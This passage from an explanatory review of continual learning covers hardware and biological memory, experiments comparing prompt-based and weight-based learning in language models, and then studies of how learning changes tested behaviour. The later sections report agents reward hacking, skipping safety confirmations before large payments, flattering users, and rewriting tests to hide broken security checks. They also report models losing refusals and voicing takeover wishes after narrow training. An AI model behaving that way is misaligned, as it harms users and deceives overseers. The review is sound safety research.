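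One lithium-based device typically lost half of its observed change within about four seconds, while a hafnium-oxide device showed no clear loss over 10,000 seconds (nearly three hours). Kipelkin also simulated synapses that combined the two, each contributing half of the connection's strength. In the table, adaptation gain is how much accuracy on a new session rose after training on it. Forgetting is how far accuracy on earlier sessions had fallen from its peak by the end. Overall accuracy is the average across all sessions so far, and guessing would give about 0.143.

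| Device | Adaptation gain | Forgetting | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast (lithium-based) | 0.158 | 0.165 | 0.439 |
| Persistent (hafnium oxide) | 0.103 | 0.083 | 0.459 |
| Both together | 0.151 | 0.119 | 0.516 |
| Best single device (a polymer) | 0.177 | 0.106 | 0.547 |

The pair kept almost all of the fast device's ability to adapt, forgot less, and was more accurate overall than either component. But it needed 35,840 memristors instead of 17,920. Every pair in the study combined a fast device with a persistent one, so some of the gain may come from having twice as many devices rather than from the two timescales. The polymer device alone also did better than the pair on all three measures, even though its memory faded within seconds. How finely a device can adjust its resistance matters too, and the lithium-based and hafnium-oxide devices both adjusted in coarse steps.

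Kipelkin then varied how long the synapses kept their content and how long the input signals took to change, each from 0.2 seconds to about 3.6 hours. Accuracy was highest, at about 0.565, when memory lasted slightly less time than the conditions it had recorded. It fell to about 0.46 when memory was far too short and to about 0.51 when memory was far too long. Forgetting was lowest when memory lasted longer than was best for accuracy. A learner in a changing environment can therefore do worse by remembering for longer, because some of what it remembers no longer applies. The best ratio of memory duration to the duration of conditions may differ for other signals. The network was simulated, and nobody has yet built it.

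### Keeping a memory while its parts are replaced

A memory can outlast the parts that hold it if something keeps renewing them. Ordinary computer memory, for example, stores bits as electric charge that leaks away, so a circuit regularly reads each bit and restores its charge before the bit becomes unreadable. *A Perspective on Electrical Generation of Spin Current* explains that this would not help a magnetic bit, because its errors are sudden flips. Rewriting a flipped bit only preserves the error, so magnetic memory needs error-correcting codes instead.

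In *Persistent Memory Through Triple-Loop Consolidation Under Stochastic Unit Turnover*, Lou (2026) simulated a more extreme case, in which new units with random content replace those that run out of energy. Each group of units handles one type of input. A separate store keeps a running average of the content of each group's active units, and new units can copy this average when they appear. Lou measured how closely each group's content matched the centre of the inputs it was supposed to represent, with 1 as a perfect match.

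With three groups and 14 runs per condition, the system scored 0.983 with the store and 0.296 without it. It also scored 0.296 when the store kept recording but new units did not copy from it, and 0.557 when they copied from the wrong group's average. In a smaller test with five runs per condition, Lou disrupted the memories and then tried to restore them. Copying the stored averages into the units once gave a score of only 0.305, about the same as having no store, while continually copying them into new units gave 0.978.

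The memory can outlast individual units, but it still requires some state that persists. Lou's design moves that state out of the units and into the store. The store survived every replacement, and so did each unit's group membership. Any corruption in the store will spread to new units as they copy from it. The tasks were also synthetic and simple, since each memory was a single average.

### Memory left in the environment

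The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single giant cell that crawls over the forest floor in search of food. It has no neurons, but it can store information in its body. The review *Thoughts from the forest floor* describes how tubes near a food source thicken while more distant ones shrink, so the shape of the network records where the food was. A later meal in the same direction can prompt the mould to use this record.

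The cell also leaves slime behind as it moves. According to *Perspectives on Principles of Cellular Behavior from the Biophysics of Protists*, this slime may help it avoid places it has already visited. If so, the ground stores about one bit per patch, recording whether the cell has been there, and the cell does not have to store this information itself. Wiping away the slime would make the cell search the same places again, and slime from another source could turn it away from places it had never been.

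This would be enough to prove that a learner's memory can lie outside its body, as the client's transcript lay outside the language model in the example of the invented plurals. It would not prove that the cell can do without lasting structure of its own, because its ability to detect slime and turn away from it has to persist between encounters. How long the record lasts would depend on the ground and the weather as well as the cell.

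## Experiments comparing the places where a language model can store what it learns

A language model can store what it learns in text or in its weights, but few experiments have compared the two on the same lessons. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, released in July 2026, tested eight learning methods on the same sequences of tasks. In most tests, every method started from Qwen3-8B, a language model with about eight billion weights.

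### The eight methods

The protocol divides learning into stages. At each stage, a method receives training data for one task and may change any part of the system, including the weights, the prompt or an external store. The researchers then test the system on every task in the sequence. The updates were small. In the main experiments, methods that train all the weights made one pass through 500 examples per stage, in about 16 steps.

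| Method | What learning changes | What reaches the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA | The system prompt | The latest prompt |
| ACE | A "playbook" of written advice | The playbook |
| SFT | All the weights | The weights |
| SDFT | All the weights | The weights, which also act as a teacher |
| GRPO | All the weights | The weights |
| SDPO | All the weights | The weights, which also produce answers to compare |
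| Cartridges | A trained KV cache | Nothing, but each new cache draws on all the data so far |
| In-place TTT | Some weights, while the model reads an input | By design, nothing, because software undoes the changes after each input |

GEPA has a language model review its results, propose rewrites of the system prompt (the instructions that come before every request) and keep the versions that score best. ACE edits its advice one entry at a time. SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to reproduce correct answers. GRPO has the model write several answers to each question and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. The version of SDPO in this study learned from pairs of better and worse answers.

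SDFT, or self-distillation fine-tuning, converts context-based learning into weight-based learning. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, used one model in two roles. The teacher sees a question $x$ together with a worked example $c$, while the student sees only the question. The student writes an answer, and training adjusts its weights $\theta$ to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's:

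$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x, c)\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability of each possible answer, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. On a tool-use task, a model with seven billion weights solved 42% of problems without a worked example in its context and all of them with one, so the model with the example could teach the model without it. The teacher's answers were also closer to the original model's than an SFT-trained model's answers were (a distance of 0.68 against 1.26), which is one reason to expect less forgetting. In the eight-method comparison, the teacher was the model from the end of the previous stage, which pulls the student towards its earlier behaviour.

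Cartridges leaves the model's weights unchanged. The model writes 8,192 practice exchanges about the training material, and training then produces a 2,048-token KV cache that makes the model respond as if the material were in its context. Software can recompute an ordinary cache from its text, but only training can produce this one. Training for each new cache uses data from all earlier stages, a form of replay that most of the competing methods lacked.

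### Backward and forward transfer

Let $R_{i,j}$ be the accuracy on task $j$ after stage $i$, where stage 0 is the original model. The matrix below is an invented example for a learner given tasks A, B and C in that order.

| | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any learning | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| After learning A | 70 | 24 | 30 |
| After learning B | 64 | 60 | 36 |
| After learning C | 58 | 40 | 55 |

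Backward transfer is the average change on earlier tasks between the stage that taught them and the end of the sequence. With $K$ stages,

$$\text{backward transfer} = \frac{(R_{K,1} - R_{1,1}) + (R_{K,2} - R_{2,2}) + \dots + (R_{K,K-1} - R_{K-1,K-1})}{K-1}$$

Accuracy fell from 70 to 58 on A and from 60 to 40 on B. Backward transfer is the average of these changes, −12 and −20, which is −16, and a negative value means forgetting.

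Forward transfer is the average effect of earlier stages on a task the learner has not reached yet:

$$\text{forward transfer} = \frac{(R_{1,2} - R_{0,2}) + (R_{2,3} - R_{0,3}) + \dots + (R_{K-1,K} - R_{0,K})}{K-1}$$

Just before learning B, the learner scored 24 on it, compared with 20 originally. Just before learning C, it scored 36 on that task, compared with 30. Forward transfer is the average of these gains, 4 and 6, which is 5.

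Neither number is enough to judge a learner. This system forgot a good deal but still finished above its starting score on all three tasks. A frozen system would score zero on both measures, apart from chance variation, because it learns nothing new and so can't forget it.

### Learning unrelated tasks in sequence

One experiment taught the model to choose software tools and fill in their settings, then to do calculations from financial reports (FinQA), and then to answer multiple-choice biology questions. GEPA gained almost 40% on FinQA during the finance stage, then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. ACE did the same to a lesser degree. Only SDFT finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels. Cartridges and In-place TTT learned little, and some of their scores fell.

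The test sets had only 50 to 128 questions. When accuracy is near 50%, a 50-question test has a standard error of about seven points, so chance could explain small differences between methods, but not GEPA's far larger loss.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From a Prompt to Repertoires*, ran seven of the eight methods three times each on the same sequence and model. They published the accuracy at every stage, so readers can calculate backward transfer. The bottom row shows their own method, which keeps several prompts.

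| Method | FinQA at the start | FinQA after learning it | FinQA after biology | Backward transfer | Final average, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | 23.2 | 53.2 | 28.1 | −12.1 | 40.6 |
| ACE | 22.8 | 44.3 | 34.8 | −4.3 | 42.1 |
| SFT | 24.3 | 29.2 | 10.3 | −10.7 | 34.9 |
| SDFT | 24.2 | 69.7 | 68.8 | −1.2 | 58.1 |
| SDPO | 23.8 | 62.8 | 58.3 | −2.3 | 58.7 |
| GRPO | 26.2 | 65.8 | 65.7 | −8.5 | 55.6 |
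| In-place TTT | 24.3 | 23.8 | 22.2 | −11.3 | 29.2 |
| Several prompts | 23.1 | 65.8 | 63.8 | −0.6 | 58.8 |

These results confirm that GEPA lost earlier learning and SDFT retained it. They also show that catastrophic forgetting can happen without changes to a model's weights. GEPA left the weights unchanged but forgot slightly more than SFT, because it kept rewriting the one prompt that held everything it had learned. Even with the stronger GPT-5.6 Luna in place of Qwen3-8B, GEPA's FinQA score fell from 68.3 to 46.2 during the biology stage.

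Some of this forgetting may be recoverable. In the original experiment, each task required its own answer format, and a correct answer in the wrong format scored zero. If a prompt tells the model to answer with a letter between two tags, the model may fail a financial question that it can still work out. *Continual Learning in Transition* reports Zheng and colleagues' finding that part of the forgetting measured in language models is recoverable in this sense.

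Another likely reason SFT did poorly is that its training data contained only short, bare answers. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained a reasoning model on medical answers that included no reasoning, SFT shortened the model's reasoning and lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%. SDFT raised accuracy to 43.7% with the same data.

### Keeping lessons apart

Liu and colleagues' method stores up to 50 prompts and chooses one for each request. When the system rewrites a prompt in response to new examples, it tests the new version on up to 20 examples that the old version had handled. If the score falls by more than 10%, it keeps the old prompt and tries to adapt another or writes a new one. After the three-task sequence, it had seven prompts, two of which served more than one task.

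This reduced forgetting to about the level of self-distillation without changing the weights. It cost an estimated $13.60 for the sequence, compared with $81.20 for SDFT and $151.20 for GRPO. Unlike weights, the prompts could also be transferred between different models. Qwen3-8B reached a final average of 65.0 with prompts developed with GPT-5.6 Luna, compared with 63.1 with prompts developed on Qwen3-8B itself.

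Having several prompts explains only part of the improvement over GEPA. In one variant, Liu and colleagues set the permitted fall to 100%. Under their rules, no rewrite can then fail the check, so the system never creates a second prompt. During the biology stage, this variant lost an average of 2.6 points on earlier tasks, compared with 0.3 with the normal check and 11.8 for GEPA. The way the system rewrites a prompt must therefore also matter.

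Separation also helps when an agent stores its history. *Routed Continual Learning* (2026) mixed tasks from seven sources into one stream of 398 problems. Some agents kept a single shared history, while others sorted each problem into a cluster with its own memory. Across four language models, the agents that sorted problems earned more reward and cost 65% to 72% less to run.

The same idea works inside the weights. Sparse memory fine-tuning adds a large table of memory entries to a model, and each training step changes only the entries that the current examples use most. This is similar to what happened in the resistor networks of Chatterjee and colleagues, which forgot less when each task left most of the resistors unchanged. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) found that models trained with this method learned about as much as with full fine-tuning or LoRA, which trains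 a small set of added weights, and forgot less than with either.

A later test was less favourable. Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, rebuilt the method on a model with half a billion weights. Accuracy on medical exam questions rose by 2.5 percentage points, and two measures of older abilities stayed within about one point of the original model's scores. In this model, full fine-tuning and LoRA improved exam accuracy more but clearly damaged the older abilities.

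### Facts that change

A learner should sometimes forget. To test this, *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compared copies of Wikipedia from four dates between November 2025 and February 2026. For each interval between copies, the researchers trained each method on 500 facts that had changed. They then tested it on changed facts and on 50 facts that stayed the same in all four copies and never appeared in the question-and-answer training.

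The score is called F1, a measure of how many words an answer shares with the correct one. In the main test, though, the score is the share of answers with an F1 of at least 0.5, since those counted as fully right and all others as wrong.

GEPA learned the changed facts best, scoring 0.18 on the first set and 0.24 on the last, while its score on stable facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Its training rewarded correct answers on changed facts and included no stable facts, so there was no penalty for getting worse on them. SDFT's score on stable facts fell from about 0.30 to about 0.15, and it also did poorly on changed facts. GRPO improved on changed facts by an average of 1.6 points, and by 6.2 points on the middle set, without a matching loss elsewhere.

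SDFT's score on stable facts no longer fell when the researchers improved the test. Many Wikipedia edits only change formatting or reorder a list, so there was often no new fact to learn. The researchers removed these edits, wrote new questions and gave partial credit for partly correct answers. SDFT and SFT still failed to learn the changed facts, while GRPO and SDPO reached about 0.22 on the last set, compared with 0.17 for the original model. The improved test used only one random seed, but it suggests that SDFT was too conservative to update its knowledge, not that it corrupted what it already knew.

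That conservatism does not always prevent a model from storing facts in its weights. Shenfeld and colleagues used about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles to teach a model about natural disasters of 2025. After SDFT, the model answered 89% of questions with every detail correct, compared with 80% after SFT and 9% after training on the raw articles. A model given the right article with each question scored 91%. On indirect questions, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid that year, the model scored 98% after SDFT and 80% after SFT.

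These facts were new to the model and did not contradict older ones, and the training questions contained about five times as much text as the articles. The Wikipedia comparison used far fewer examples, and its teacher was an earlier version of the model that might still contain the outdated information. The 91% is a best case for an external store, because in practice a search tool would sometimes find the wrong article.

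### Company filings and web tasks

The study also tested whether a learner could pick up a weak pattern from many years of data. US companies file annual reports called 10-Ks, and the model had to predict from each report whether the company's share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. It trained on reports from 2015 to 2020 in order. The original model was right about half the time.

Cartridges scored between 55% and 58% on both past and future years. SDFT stayed near 50% on past years, but its accuracy on future years rose to about 62%. By the end of the sequence, the only future reports left in the test set were the 50 from 2020, so the 62% figure has a standard error of about seven points. GEPA, ACE and GRPO got worse at predicting future years. GEPA had filled its prompt with general advice about financial analysis, and GRPO depends on rewards that are mostly noise in this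 task. GRPO had been the best of the weight-based methods at updating facts, which suggests that the right method depends on how reliable the feedback is.

In the last setting, an agent used web applications such as Gmail, and each step depended on the one before. For example, the agent might have to create a label, rename it and then apply it to an email. Part of the state was in the mailbox, outside the agent. With an ACE playbook, a model with 32 billion weights completed 46.5% of three-step sequences, up from 32.4%. Qwen3-8B completed none of the three-step sequences without training. After SFT, it completed 40.0% of them, but only 6.7% of ten-step sequences.

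These figures do not allow a comparison between playbooks and weights. The two methods used different models, and the smaller model learned from successful runs by larger models rather than from its own experience. The playbook also had no separate test set. The experiment does show that both kinds of storage can improve an agent's work.

### Weight changes that do not last

In-place TTT separates two things that usually go together, changing the weights and keeping the change. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, designed it to help models use long texts. The model reads a text in chunks, typically of 512 or 1,024 tokens. In selected layers it processes each chunk with the current version of one weight matrix and then updates that matrix:

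$$W_i = W_{i-1} + \eta\, V_i^{\top} Z_i$$

The rows of $Z_i$ are the vectors that the chunk's tokens feed into the matrix, the rows of $V_i$ are targets with information about the tokens that follow, and $\eta$ is a learning rate. Like the matrix in linear attention, $W$ accumulates a sum that carries information from earlier text to later text. Software restores the original matrix at the end of the document. On a long-text benchmark, updating $W$ this way raised the accuracy of a model with four billion weights from 74.3% to 78.7% at 64,000 tokens.

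If the reset is complete, each answer depends only on the original weights and the current input. The system is then frozen in the sense defined at the start, even though its weights keep changing. A weight change produces lasting learning only if something preserves it, so this system has no earlier learning to forget and cannot use one document to do better on the next.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* included In-place TTT as a reference point for this reason. The method's accuracy on the company filings averaged 46.9%, varying between 34.5% and 51.5%, and never moved clearly away from its starting level. The researchers concluded that it neither learned nor lost anything.

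However, some weight changes lasted in their experiment, so it was not a clean test of persistence. At each stage, they also trained the model for 50 steps on all the data so far and passed the trained weights to the next stage. Liu and colleagues found that the method's accuracy on tool use fell from 57.8% at the start to 31.2% at the end. A complete reset would have prevented such a fall, apart from chance, so some harmful changes must have lasted in their version too. The point about resets follows from the definition of a frozen system and does not depend on either experiment. To measure how much persistence contributes, researchers would have to run two copies that make identical weight changes and let only one keep them.

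### Larger models and plain context

Most tests in the eight-method study used one small model without step-by-step reasoning, and its researchers caution that larger models may behave differently. Model size matters for self-distillation because the teacher has to learn from the example in its context. Shenfeld and colleagues found that SDFT scored lower than SFT on a model with three billion weights, but four points higher with seven billion and seven points higher with 14 billion.

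The study also left out the simplest alternative, keeping the earlier material in the context. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026), a different benchmark from the CL-bench of Dou and colleagues, included it when testing leading models on sequences of related problems. In one task, an agent answered 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure table names, some of which changed, along with some formats, in a migration halfway through the task. An agent that remembered what it had found could answer later questions with fewer queries.

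They measured learning by running each system with and without its memory of earlier problems. If $\bar r^{\,\mathrm{sf}}$ is the average reward with memory, $\bar r^{\,\mathrm{sl}}$ the average without it and $r_{\max}$ the highest possible, the normalised gain is

$$\hat g = \frac{\bar r^{\,\mathrm{sf}} - \bar r^{\,\mathrm{sl}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r^{\,\mathrm{sl}}}$$

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it has gained 15 of the 60 points available, a quarter of the possible improvement. This fraction separates learning from existing ability, which a plain success rate does not. For example, *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) reports that the best of 17 agent setups, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of 600 professional assignments while keeping notes and skills between assignments, but some of that success reflects what the model could already do.

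The largest gain on the benchmark by Asawa and colleagues was 25.4%, for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context. With its own notepad instead, the same model gained 18.2%. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with full history, 20.2% with a system that automatically extracts and retrieves memories, and 8.6% with ACE, which cost more than three times as much as full history. Sonnet's notepad preserved more useful knowledge when conditions changed, but full history helped it adapt faster afterwards. Each sequence had only tens of problems, which favours a method that keeps everything.

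The tradeoff between learning quickly and retaining old lessons also appears when two kinds of stored text are compared. *Learning on the Job* (2026) compared agents with fixed weights that stored either instructions or past experience. Of 84 tasks that the agents could not solve without memory, those with stored instructions learned to solve 22, and those with stored experience learned to solve five. But the agents with stored experience kept solving 88% of the tasks they had mastered, compared with 65% for those with instructions, although the margin of error on that difference was wide.

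Asawa and colleagues did not test any method that changes weights. Excluding temporary weight changes, the largest models known to have been trained on new material in these experiments had 14 billion parameters. The evidence on weight-based learning therefore comes from much weaker models than those that produced the best results with context and notes.

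## Experiments on how learning changes behaviour that was already tested

Before releasing a language model, a developer might confirm that it refuses to write malicious code, asks before deleting a file and marks a wrong proof as wrong. The experiments on forgetting mostly tested skills and knowledge of facts, but later learning can also change this kind of behaviour, sometimes without any loss of skill.

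To measure how learning changes a system's behaviour, researchers have to keep the test the same while the system learns. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, showed why by giving an agent 1,867 emails from one mailbox at Enron, an energy company that was close to collapse. The agent's violations, such as disclosing confidential information, increased over time, but they also increased for an agent without memory, because the emails themselves were becoming more sensitive. In their main experiments, the researchers therefore saved snapshots of an agent's memory at intervals, asked every snapshot the same questions, and compared the answers with those of an agent without memory.

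### Notes and unpredictable results

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, tested agents that write notes after each task and use them in later ones. One method, Agent Workflow Memory, saves step-by-step procedures from successful attempts, and the other, ReasoningBank, saves more general lessons from both successes and failures. The agents used a web browser for tasks such as looking up orders or planning routes. The main benchmark, WebArena, has 812 such tasks. Most experiments used GPT-5-mini. After each task, the model that wrote the notes received the pass or fail result.

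The researchers ran each experiment three times. On one set of 180 tasks, the best and worst runs differed by 4.4 percentage points even without notes, and by 7.8 points with ReasoningBank. Across all the task sets and both methods, results varied more with notes than without them in 17 of 24 comparisons. A lucky or unlucky attempt early in a run changes the notes, which then affect later attempts and what the agent writes about them. The evidence that notes add to the variation was weaker for two other models, although their runs also differed widely. Test results for one learning agent are therefore only a limited guide to how another will behave, even if both start with the same weights and meet the same tasks in the same order.

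The order of the tasks mattered too. In WebArena's usual order, which tends to put easier tasks first, ReasoningBank raised the average success rate from 54.8% to 56.3%, a gain small enough to be due to chance. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, the rate fell to 49.8% in one order and 50.7% in another, about 4.5 points below the same agent without notes. This drop came from ordinary use, as nobody had tried to mislead the agents. Giving the note-writing model more information, including the scoring criteria and any error messages from the website, recovered 31% of the lost performance.

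Some of the notes also recorded a shortcut. When the map website failed to load a route, agents sometimes estimated the distance with the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance between two points on a globe. One task was to check whether a driver could get from Pittsburgh's airport to Duquesne University within an hour. The agent calculated a straight-line distance of 21.7 km, multiplied it by about 1.3 to allow for roads, and answered yes. The scoring program checked only for the word "yes", so the attempt passed, and the agent saved the method as a "robust" fallback. Agents that saved this method earlier retrieved it more often in later tasks.

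Ye and colleagues describe this as reward hacking, earning a reward without doing the task as intended. The case is mild because the agent explained in its answer that the route planner had failed and that it was estimating. But the scoring error, which would otherwise have affected one answer, led the agent to repeat the behaviour.

### How a small request becomes a general rule

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) studied changes in behaviour more directly. An agent first did a minor chore, such as deleting an out-of-date to-do file. When it asked for confirmation, a scripted user replied that there was no need to keep asking, and the agent wrote a note about this. The researchers then loaded the note into a new session with a high-stakes task, such as a payment run that would send $1.2 million to an unverified account. They counted an action as unsafe if the agent went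 ahead without the check that would have revealed the problem.

Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 took unsafe actions less than 1% of the time. With notes, the rate was between 66% and 81% for Sonnet and between 35% and 58% for Opus, depending on the type of task. The notes came only from coding chores, yet they affected everyday tasks about as much as coding ones. Part of the problem was how the notes were written, as an automated judge rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than what the user had said.

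Other harmless requests had similar effects:

- After users who were upset had asked for kindness, Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's weaker poem to a better one 55% of the time, compared with 21% without memory.
- After users had complained that earlier feedback was too soft, Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, compared with about 1%.
- After ten sessions of correctly updating out-of-date software tests, Claude Opus 4.8 cheated on 74% of a set of programming problems that an agent could pass only by cheating, compared with 29%.

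A stronger model was not reliably safer. Claude Fable 5's cheating rate rose only from 18% to 19%, but after complaints about soft feedback it claimed to find flaws in 54% of sound arguments. The requests were ordinary, but the researchers designed the later scenarios to expose harmful effects. The percentages therefore show how strongly a note can change behaviour, not how often this happens to real users.

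### Harm that grows with experience

Al-Tawaha and colleagues measured how assistants' behaviour changes as harmless records accumulate. They simulated assistants for a medical practice and a university registrar, using eight memory designs. In one illustrative case, an assistant answers a diabetic patient's question about medication with details from another diabetic patient's records. On questions that had already caused trouble in a pilot test, memory-related violations rose to 30–50% in designs that search widely through past interactions, but often stayed at 10–20% in a design that kept only recent material.

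Unlike Ye and colleagues, they found that the content of the memory mattered more than its order. The difference probably comes from what the agents stored. A patient's details are the same whenever they arrive, but a lesson from a task depends on how the agent attempted it, which in turn depends on the notes it already had.

Experience can also make an agent refuse fewer harmful requests. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, had a coding agent summarise strategies from three rounds of software repair, then asked it for harmful code. Its refusal rate was 99.4% without the strategies and 54.4% with them. The share of requests for which it produced harmful code rose less, from 0.6% to 20.6%, which means many of the requests it no longer refused still did not result in harmful code.

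The decline can be sudden. In a separate run, Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent every ten rounds. Its behaviour was still stable at the round 50 test, but its safety had collapsed by the round 60 test. Between the two tests, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it went on to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings. This was one run with ten test questions, so it shows that abrupt changes are possible but is little evidence of how common they are.

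### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a model on one subject can change its behaviour on unrelated ones. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws and found that it then expressed harmful views on unrelated subjects, including statements that it wished to take over the world. They called this emergent misalignment.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 models with publicly available weights. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, which separates the effect of the flaws from that of further training. They asked each copy to complete 240 sentences. One began, "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code said it would end the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code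 described confronting the person with a gun.

GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the other 12 models became misaligned in both training runs, and three more did in one run. The two were very large, with 235 billion and 671 billion weights. On a ten-point alignment scale, training on insecure code lowered the larger model's score by 3.1 points more than training on secure code did in one run, and by 4.4 points more in the other.

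Misalignment also appeared late in training, after the models had learned, on average, 93% of the coding task. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned. Early stopping helps a developer who can test a series of saved versions and choose one. But a system that learns continually from its own work has no natural end to its training, so someone would have to decide when each lesson was complete.

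The size of the effect depends on the training data as well as the model. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial material raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. Schreiber and Goldstein report that other researchers have produced the effect with medical and legal material, and with harmless examples of reward hacking.

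One explanation is that a general tendency is easier to learn than a narrow one. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes work by Soligo and colleagues, who found that different kinds of narrow training lead to a similar internal representation of general misalignment. They argue that this broad solution is more stable than one that applies only to the training task. However, misalignment spreads unevenly. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's internal activity on test questions before narrow training, and could use it to predict how well aligned the model's answers would be afterwards. A tester may therefore be able to tell in advance which behaviour is most at risk.

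In all these experiments, researchers chose the training data deliberately. The results show what weight changes can do, but if a system trains on its own ordinary work, that data may never contain such a concentrated set of bad examples.

### Safety training as something a model can forget

A model also learns through training to refuse harmful requests, so later training unrelated to safety could still overwrite its refusals. On this view, the erosion of safety training is a form of catastrophic forgetting.

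The self-training experiments of Shao and colleagues, in which no one steered the training towards harm, fit this explanation. They tested models that had improved by setting themselves coding problems and solving them, and all the models became less safe. They point out that this can happen even when the training data contain nothing explicitly harmful. When they tested safety every ten steps during 200 steps of training, it declined gradually, unlike the sudden collapse in the customer service simulation. Another agent, which had trained itself to use a computer, stopped refusing harmful instructions and avoiding phishing websites, which Shao and colleagues describe as "catastrophic forgetting" of its awareness of risk.

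Forgetting explains why a model stops refusing requests better than it explains a new wish to harm people, because earlier training had not instilled that wish. But the two changes may be related. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with better initial alignment lost more of it when trained on insecure code, and they interpret this as erosion of something the models already had. They acknowledge that those models may instead be more sensitive to further training of any kind. A stronger test would check whether methods that protect old skills, such as replaying old training material, protect refusals equally well.

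### Changes within the context

Experience can affect an agent's behaviour through the context alone. In some experiments, Liang and colleagues gave the agent a transcript of the earlier session in place of its note. The transcripts raised the rate of unsafe actions to between 10% and 60% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, usually less than notes did. The difference between notes and transcripts was much larger in a test of whether agents would hide a broken security check by rewriting a correct software test. Claude Sonnet 5 hid the fault in 82% of cases with its own notes, 1% with transcripts and 3% with no memory. A transcript records the circumstances in which a user gave permission or a repair was appropriate, but a short note often leaves them out.

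The amount of text in an agent's context also affects its behaviour. Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested agents that run on a user's own computer and keep their memory in plain text files. Each test included a workflow note, written by the agent, that could lead it to expose passwords or other credentials. The researchers added between zero and 20,000 tokens of routine conversations with software developers. Violations increased with the amount of added text in all seven combinations of model and platform. GPT-5.4's violation rate reached 10% on one platform and 30% on the other. Because the risky note was the same each time, the added text must have caused the increase. The researchers suggest that this text draws the model's attention away from safety instructions and makes handling credentials seem routine.

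Deliberately chosen examples can have a broader effect. Schreiber and Goldstein cite Afonin and colleagues, who put harmful medical or security examples in a model's context and found broad misalignment in 2% to 17% of answers. Insecure code in the context had no such effect, although training a model on it can cause misalignment.

These experiments added text to a model's context before testing the model. They did not follow one conversation over many hours, so they do not show how quickly refusals or accuracy decline during a long session. The longest added text was 20,000 tokens, which is short compared with the million-token contexts that the defenders of notes have in mind.

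### Whether removing the lesson restores the old behaviour

If a system's weights have not changed, removing everything else it has learned restores its tested behaviour, but it is hard to make sure nothing is left.

In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a secret code, had software summarise the agent's memory, and then deleted the original record. When they asked a model with seven billion weights for the code, it gave the right answer about two thirds of the time. Models that had not received the code never produced it. In another test, no complete copy of the code remained, but separate records held its three parts along with a rule for combining them. Three models reassembled the code in 62% to 99% of cases. Recovery stopped when the software also removed or rebuilt every summary based on the deleted record.

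That remedy worked because the software had recorded the source of every summary. The experiment also used exact codes, and a habit such as skipping confirmation may be harder to trace because several notes can encourage it without sharing the same wording.

The table compares ways of reversing a change in behaviour. The row on internal signals refers to the Llama model trained on risky financial material.

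| What holds the change | Attempted reversal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Clear the context | Original behaviour returns if nothing was saved elsewhere |
| Notes | Start a session without them | Unsafe actions below 1%, compared with 35% to 81% with notes (Liang and colleagues) |
| Notes | Keep them, but tell the agent to use them only for reference | Refusals rise from 54.4% to 66.9%, compared with 99.4% originally (Shao and colleagues) |
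| Weights | Train again on safety | Safe answers rise from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the original level (Shao and colleagues) |
| Weights | Adjust internal signals while the model runs | Misaligned answers fall from 40.7% to between 20.8% and 24.2%, compared with none originally |
| Weights | Restore a snapshot from before the change | Original behaviour returns, but all later learning is lost |

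Weights have no separate entry for each lesson, so a developer cannot remove one bad lesson by deleting its entry. Restoring a snapshot of the weights completely reverses a change, but only if the developer saved one before the change and can tell when the change happened.

Restoring a system also does not undo what it did in the meantime. When agents in the study by Liang and colleagues hid broken security checks, they usually rewrote the test to expect the faulty result. Deleting the agent's notes would leave the altered test in place, and the test would fail if somebody fixed the fault. Another agent that read the test could also mistake the faulty behaviour for the correct one.

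### Three proposed routes to changed goals

An agent that skips a check because of a note may still be trying to do what its user wants. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay from a 2026 series on continual learning, proposes three ways that learning after release might also change a model's goals. These are arguments about future systems, not experimental findings.

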